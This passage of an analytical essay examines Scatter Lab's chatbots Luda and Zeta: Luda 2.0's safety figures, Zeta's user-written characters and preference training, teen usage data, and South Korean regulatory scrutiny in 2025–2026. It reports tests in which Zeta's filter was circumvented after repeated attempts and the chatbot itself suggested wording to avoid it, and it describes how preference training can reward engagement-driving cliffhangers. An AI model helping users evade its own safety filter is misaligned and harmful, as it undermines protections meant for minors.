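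The way Luda 1.0 worked supports Oh. A child picks up rude words from the people around it, but Luda 1.0 only selected stored sentences and did not learn from its users. Kim himself had stressed the difference from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to make racist remarks within a day of its release in 2016. He said Luda would not learn from conversations immediately, because human labellers would first mark what was acceptable. The comparison with a child fits that plan better than the product people were using. Kim expected the first results of the training by the end of March 2021, but the company suspended Luda within days.

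### What the company reported about Luda 2.0

Luda 2.0 officially launched on 27 October 2022, two months after Kim presented the ethics checklist. According to Seungjin Lee, in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, the new version composed its replies with a generative model called Luda Gen1, and Scatter Lab said it had pseudonymised the training data. The company had also introduced a model to detect abusive users and a system to penalise them.

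Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI*, a November 2023 profile, says the detection model looked for sexual content, aggression and bias in users' messages. Luda then avoided the subject or gave a prepared reply, such as "Isn't that a prejudice?" to an attack on a minority. To reduce bias, the company had discarded the old training data and used new data without specific information on gender or age.

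These measures went well beyond the one sentence on harassment that Oh found in the checklist, so the company's practice was better than its text. Their value depends on how often the model recognises abuse, especially when users use euphemisms, and neither report gives a detection rate. Removing information on gender and age is also a limited remedy, because the content of a message can still reveal that a young woman wrote it to her boyfriend.

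Scatter Lab did publish one safety measurement. In a random sample, 99.56% of Luda 2.0's replies were safe, against a target of 99%, so about one reply in 227 was unsafe. By the company's count, some users had more than 300 exchanges on their first day. If each exchange included one reply and these users faced the average risk, they would have received at least 1.3 unsafe replies each that day, on average. How bad that is depends on what the company counted as unsafe, which could range from a tactless joke to encouragement of self-harm.

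A random sample also consists mostly of ordinary conversation. A chatbot can score 99.56% on one and still regularly fail on questions about lesbians, if few people ask them. A separate score for deliberate provocations would have tested the lesson from the pilot much better.

The other results came from a three-week comparison with the previous model in October 2022. Weekly conversation per user rose by about 40%, and the share of users with more than 300 exchanges on the first day rose by 67%. Users took about 85% more screenshots and sent over 63% more photos. Scatter Lab presented these figures as improvements, and they suggest that people enjoyed the new version. They are also a reason for caution, because a user who talks 40% more at the same error rate receives 40% more unsafe replies.

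At the launch, Kim said he wanted Luda to become a friend who helps everyone live a happy life, not just a chatbot that talks well. By November 2023, people were spending an average of 16 minutes a day with it. The company had also added a male character, Kang Daon, a warm and attentive 25-year-old art student. Oh asks whether things would have gone differently if Luda had been a man, and Scatter Lab could now find out by comparing how often users abused each character.

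### From a vocation to a business

In 2021 Kim called making AI friends his vocation. In 2023 he was also selling the technology to other companies through Scatter Lab's PingPong Studio, a platform on which clients could build their own characters in two to three months. It included tools to prevent abusive language. The platform's first partner was SK Telecom, which added characters to its AI assistant. Kim expected demand from gaming, entertainment, commerce, education and mental health care.

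The last of these is much riskier than a chatbot for fun. A reply that is merely tactless to a bored student could seriously harm someone in a crisis, so a 99% target that seems acceptable for small talk would be far too low for a counselling service. The safeguards would also have to work for characters Scatter Lab had not designed.

In September 2025 the company's in-house lawyer, Ha Joo-young, rather than Kim, described the lessons of Luda in *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* (Moon, 2025). Ha said that Scatter Lab could not risk another mistake and had built new anonymisation processes, brought in outside experts and redefined the product. By then the main concern was teenagers' use of Zeta. Kim missed two parliamentary hearings on such questions in October 2026, citing trips abroad, Lee Na-yeon of ZDNet Korea reported. The following month he took personal charge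 of a new safety team for the app, according to Edaily.

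## What has been observed in Zeta

Luda was a single character designed by Scatter Lab, and users met her as a friend. In Zeta, which the company launched in 2024, users create the characters. They describe a character's personality and way of speaking in a prompt, set up a situation, and play out a story with the character. By September 2025 Zeta had about a million characters. Jung Ji-su, who leads the product, told Moon of The Korea Herald that the company had expected people to enjoy a slightly wider choice of characters, but users wanted to be the protagonist of a continuing story.

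Kim defended Luda as a friend for people who lacked one, but Scatter Lab markets Zeta as entertainment. In September 2026 the company added a "visual novel" mode to Zeta, in which the character's expression and the background change with the dialogue, according to Lee Na-yeon of ZDNet Korea.

The change makes a safety review much harder. A team could debate Luda's persona before launch, but not a million personas written by users. Scatter Lab still has some control over which characters people meet, because the app recommends popular ones. Hostility, a fault in Luda, is often the point of a story in Zeta, where one of the most popular characters is a school bully who swears at the user. Blocking every insult would ruin that story, so the software has to distinguish insults that belong to the fiction from those that don't.

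### What a choice between two replies rewards

Zeta runs on Spotwrite-1, a small language model that Scatter Lab built. The app often shows users two possible replies to choose between, and the company retrains the model on their choices. Jung calls this a "data flywheel".

Developers commonly give each reply a score *r* and estimate the chance that a user prefers reply A to reply B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A's score is one point higher. Developers fit the scores to users' recorded choices, then adjust the model to produce higher-scoring replies. Scatter Lab may do this differently, but any method that learns from such choices rewards whatever makes people pick a reply.

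Suppose a 15-year-old writes at one in the morning that she has school tomorrow, and she can choose between two replies. One wishes her good night, and the other starts a confession and breaks off in the middle. If most users pick the confession, the model will produce more cliffhangers just when people are about to stop chatting, even if nobody at the company intends this. The choice records which reply she liked at that moment, but not whether she regretted it the next day.

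Heavy users probably also have the most influence on the model, unless the company corrects for differences in usage. Someone who sends ten times as many messages will face roughly ten times as many choices.

Engaging replies don't have to conflict with limited use. People may pick a reply because it is funnier and then put down the phone satisfied, and Scatter Lab could train the model to accept a goodbye. But Jung told Moon that what mattered was whether a reply felt emotionally engaging, not whether it was accurate. A daily time limit doesn't stop the model from learning how to make people want another session.

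### How much people use it

Moon reported June 2025 figures from two market research firms. WiseApp Retail counted total hours and users, and Mobile Index measured average daily time. Lee Na-yeon reported Mobile Index's user count for the first half of 2026. *'관계형 AI'에 빠져든 1020… 과몰입·유해 대화 노출 주의보* (Choi Hye-rim and Jang Min-kwon, 2026) also contains newer data, which the lawmaker Kim Woo-young presented in parliament that October.

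| Measure | Period | Zeta | ChatGPT | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | June 2025 | 52.48 million hours | 42.54 million hours | WiseApp Retail |
| Monthly users | June 2025 | 3.04 million | 18.44 million | WiseApp Retail |
| Time per user per month | June 2025 | 17.3 hours | 2.3 hours | WiseApp Retail |
| Average daily time | June 2025 | 2 hours 46 minutes | Not given | Mobile Index |
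| Average monthly users | First half of 2026 | 1.29 million | Not given | Mobile Index |
| Total time per month | Presented in October 2026 | About 110 million hours | Less than half of Zeta's | Kim Woo-young |

The June 2025 figures cover only mobile apps in South Korea. This favors Zeta in the comparison with ChatGPT, which many people use on a computer at work.

The two firms' averages also look incompatible. Mobile Index's average of 2 hours and 46 minutes a day adds up to 83 hours a month, nearly five times WiseApp's average. Mobile Index may have averaged only over the people who opened the app on a given day, in which case the figures would fit a typical user who opens Zeta about six days a month. The firms may also disagree about the number of users, since Scatter Lab reported only about 900,000 a month in August 2025, less than a third of WiseApp's count. If Scatter Lab's number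 and WiseApp's total hours are both right, the average user spent about 58 hours a month on the app.

The 2026 total is about twice the June 2025 total. Choi and Jang do not say which month the 2026 total covers or whether it includes the web version, so the real growth is uncertain. Dividing the 2026 total by Mobile Index's figure of 1.29 million users gives about 85 hours per user per month, or 2.8 hours a day.

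It is also unclear how many of these users are teenagers. The headline of Moon's article refers to a million Korean teens, but the article gives about 900,000 users of all ages, most of them probably under 20. Even just over half of that number would equal about one in eight Koreans aged 12 to 19. Scatter Lab said 87% of its users were in their teens or twenties but did not separate the two groups. Zeta's closest rival, Wrtn's Crack, had roughly 600,000 users in October 2026, and 48.8% of them were teenagers, according to Cho Byeo-ri of the newspaper ETNews.

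None of these figures measures harm. Three hours a day might lead one teenager to lose sleep and friends, while for another it might replace three hours of television. Jung said some users had spent more than 1,000 hours with one character over eight months, about four hours a day. That is a good reason to study these users, but it doesn't show how they are doing.

In July 2026, Lee Na-yeon described a survey by the charity ChildFund Korea that comes a little closer to measuring effects on users. Of 3,300 young people aged 14 and over, 94.4% had used an AI chatbot, and 75.3% of those had acted on its answers or seriously considered doing so. But the survey covered every kind of chatbot, and the answers could include advice on revising for an exam.

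### A reporter's test and a film rating

In September 2025 Moon subscribed to Zeta's ad-free version and had little trouble steering one of the characters towards sex. The replies were clearly suggestive but not pornographic. This single test shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how often. Moon also does not give the account's registered age, so a 15-year-old might have received different replies.

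Ha Joo-young, the company's lawyer, said that no system could be flawless with 2.3 billion conversations a month. That would be more than 2,500 per user, so the number probably refers to individual exchanges. Even a filter that handled 99.99% of them correctly would make 230,000 mistakes a month. Ha's point is fair, but such a large volume also makes the actual error rate important, and Ha did not give one.

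Both app stores rated Zeta as suitable from the age of 12. Scatter Lab banned users under 14 and applied a stricter content standard, similar to a film rating of 15 and over. A 14-year-old could therefore use content that the company considered suitable only from 15. No outside body reviewed the rating, which was also a weakness of the ethics checklist.

Lee Chang-ho, a senior researcher at the National Youth Policy Institute, objected to the comparison with films. Lee believes Zeta is a more intense experience for teenagers because they help write the scene and play a part in it, rather than only watching. The objection is plausible and weakens the case for using a film standard. But a user can also steer a story away from something unpleasant, which a cinema audience cannot do. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare teenagers who role-play a scene with others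 who watch or read it.

Lee's team had surveyed nearly 6,000 middle and high school students in early 2024. Most used generative AI for about 30 minutes a day, mainly for homework. This supports Lee's description of Zeta as an outlier in usage time, but the survey did not test how role-play affects users.

### Whether the law can reach Zeta

Lee Sun-goo, an assistant professor of science and technology policy at Yonsei University, told Moon that privacy law could punish Scatter Lab over Luda because that was a simple case of data misuse. Zeta's risks are overuse by adolescents, sexualised role-play and blurred emotional boundaries. Lee argued that fixed legal rules alone cannot deal with these risks, and that South Korea lacked a framework of principles for AI that changes how people relate to one another.

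The contrast is slightly overstated, since privacy law never covered Luda's hateful replies or its persona. The point about Zeta has better support. Lee Na-yeon reported in July 2026 that the National Assembly Research Service, which advises parliament, had found that South Korea's network and youth protection laws focus on restricting access to published material and are difficult to apply to private conversations that a chatbot generates in real time. Privacy law gives special protection to children under 14, while the youth protection law covers everyone under 19, which leaves a gap for those aged 14 to 18.

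Fixed rules could do more than Lee Sun-goo suggests. A legislature can require proof of age or cap daily use, and a regulator can check whether a company complies. Kim Na-jeong of the research service proposed limiting night-time notifications and requiring companies to publish their risk assessments. Emotional dependence is harder to regulate because no number of hours or list of forbidden words defines it. The national principles of August 2026 include a warning against relying too heavily on AI, but they aren't binding.

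### The reports and hearings of October 2026

On 11 October 2026, Edaily's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* reported a controversy over harmful sexual conversations in Zeta involving characters written as minors. Kang Tae-jin of Asia News Agency reported that the person who tested Zeta had not gone through adult verification.

Choi and Jang report that the office of lawmaker Hwang Jung-a tested Safe Mode, Zeta's default setting, which is supposed to exclude material that the law treats as harmful to minors. Only verified adults can switch to a less restricted mode. The detection model blocked about 200 messages, but some harmful replies appeared after repeated attempts to get around it. In some cases the chatbot itself suggested wording that would avoid the filter.

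The 200 blocked messages are weak evidence of the filter's success rate, which also depends on how many harmful replies got through. If two did, the filter blocked 99%, but if 200 did, it blocked only half. The testers were trying to defeat the filter, so their results apply more to a determined user than to a typical one. Determined users still matter because they can share methods that work, as they did with Luda. The check also makes it less likely that Moon's result a year earlier was a fluke.

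On 12 October, Scatter Lab responded by announcing default limits for teenagers of three hours of use a day and 100,000 won (about 70 dollars) of spending a month, to take effect by the end of the year. Lee Na-yeon reported that the app would suggest a break as the time ran out and then block further use. In September, Wrtn had announced the same limits for Crack, starting in early 2027, but would let teenagers exceed them with a guardian's consent.

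Three hours is slightly more than the average daily time that Mobile Index measured in June 2025, so the limit would restrict the heaviest users and leave an average day unchanged. It would not make conversations within those three hours safer, an objection that Choi and Jang also report. It also depends on knowing who is a teenager. A 16-year-old could avoid the limit by typing in a false birth date, unless it applied to everyone who had not proved they were an adult.

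The announcement came on the day parliament's science and communications committee expected Kim to testify about the dangers of AI chatbots. In a statement, Kim said it was important that teenagers could enjoy Zeta safely, and promised to take an active part in discussions with the government and industry. He did not attend the hearing, citing a trip abroad. He also declined to attend the education committee's hearing on 23 October because of a trip to Japan, which Lee Na-yeon reported was for a forum.

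The science committee had also summoned Kim in 2025, over fears that Zeta exposed teenagers to sexual and violent conversations, but the session broke down before anyone could question him. After two years of summonses, lawmakers had the company's prepared statements but no answers from Kim under questioning. His absences don't show whether Zeta is safe.

The Korea Media Communications Standards Commission, which reviews online content, met 15 AI chat companies in October. It had found sexual images and conversations on some of the services, and asked the companies to separate adult content and to verify ages through users' mobile phones instead of letting people type in an age. It later sent Scatter Lab, Wrtn and others advance notice that it might designate their services as media harmful to young people, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *'19금' 캐릭터챗 심의 초읽기…업계, 청소년 보호 고삐*. The commission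 is thus trying to apply the youth protection law to live chat, despite the difficulties the parliamentary researchers described.

### The App Store and the safety team

On 7 November Scatter Lab announced that new users could no longer download Zeta from Apple's App Store. Lee Na-yeon reported that people who already had the app could keep using and paying for it, and that new iPhone users could use the web version. The removal therefore slowed Zeta's growth more than it protected the teenagers already using it.

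Apple's reason for removing Zeta is unknown. Scatter Lab believed the removal was related to standards for protecting users abroad, but said Apple had not given it a specific explanation. Apple had tightened its rules on AI-generated sexual images in October. In November it introduced a minimum rating of 18 for apps whose virtual companions offer romantic or sexual content, and gave developers until 12 January 2027 to declare such features. Several similar foreign apps had disappeared from the store in October, which suggests a wider policy, but Crack remained available, so Apple had not removed every app of this kind. The removal is weak evidence about Zeta's content until Apple explains it.

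The new rating could affect Zeta more than the removal. Wrtn decided to raise Crack's iPhone rating to 18. If Zeta has to do the same, it may lose many of the teenagers who drove its growth.

On 17 November Scatter Lab announced a Trust & Safety team led directly by Kim. Edaily lists Kim and Park Se-woong as the company's two chief executives. The company said it would assign half of its main AI developers to work on models that check content and conversations. The models would review a character's text and images when a user creates it, before its release, and before the app displays it to others. Each story would receive an age rating, and a separate model would check the live dialogue.

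Checking live dialogue is the most important part of the plan, because a harmless character description can still lead to a harmful conversation. Assigning half of the developers is a much larger commitment than anything in the 2022 checklist. Some other measures are less new. The company promised regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI, and guidance when a conversation turns to suicide or self-harm, but in October it had said that Zeta already displayed a permanent AI label and referred users to counselling after repeated mentions of self-harm.

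Announcing the safeguards does not show that they work. Scatter Lab could provide evidence by letting outsiders repeat the lawmaker's check on the new system and publish how many of their attempts succeeded. As of 17 November, the limits on time and spending had not taken effect, and Zeta had not returned to the App Store. The commission was still collecting the companies' responses before deciding on the designation.
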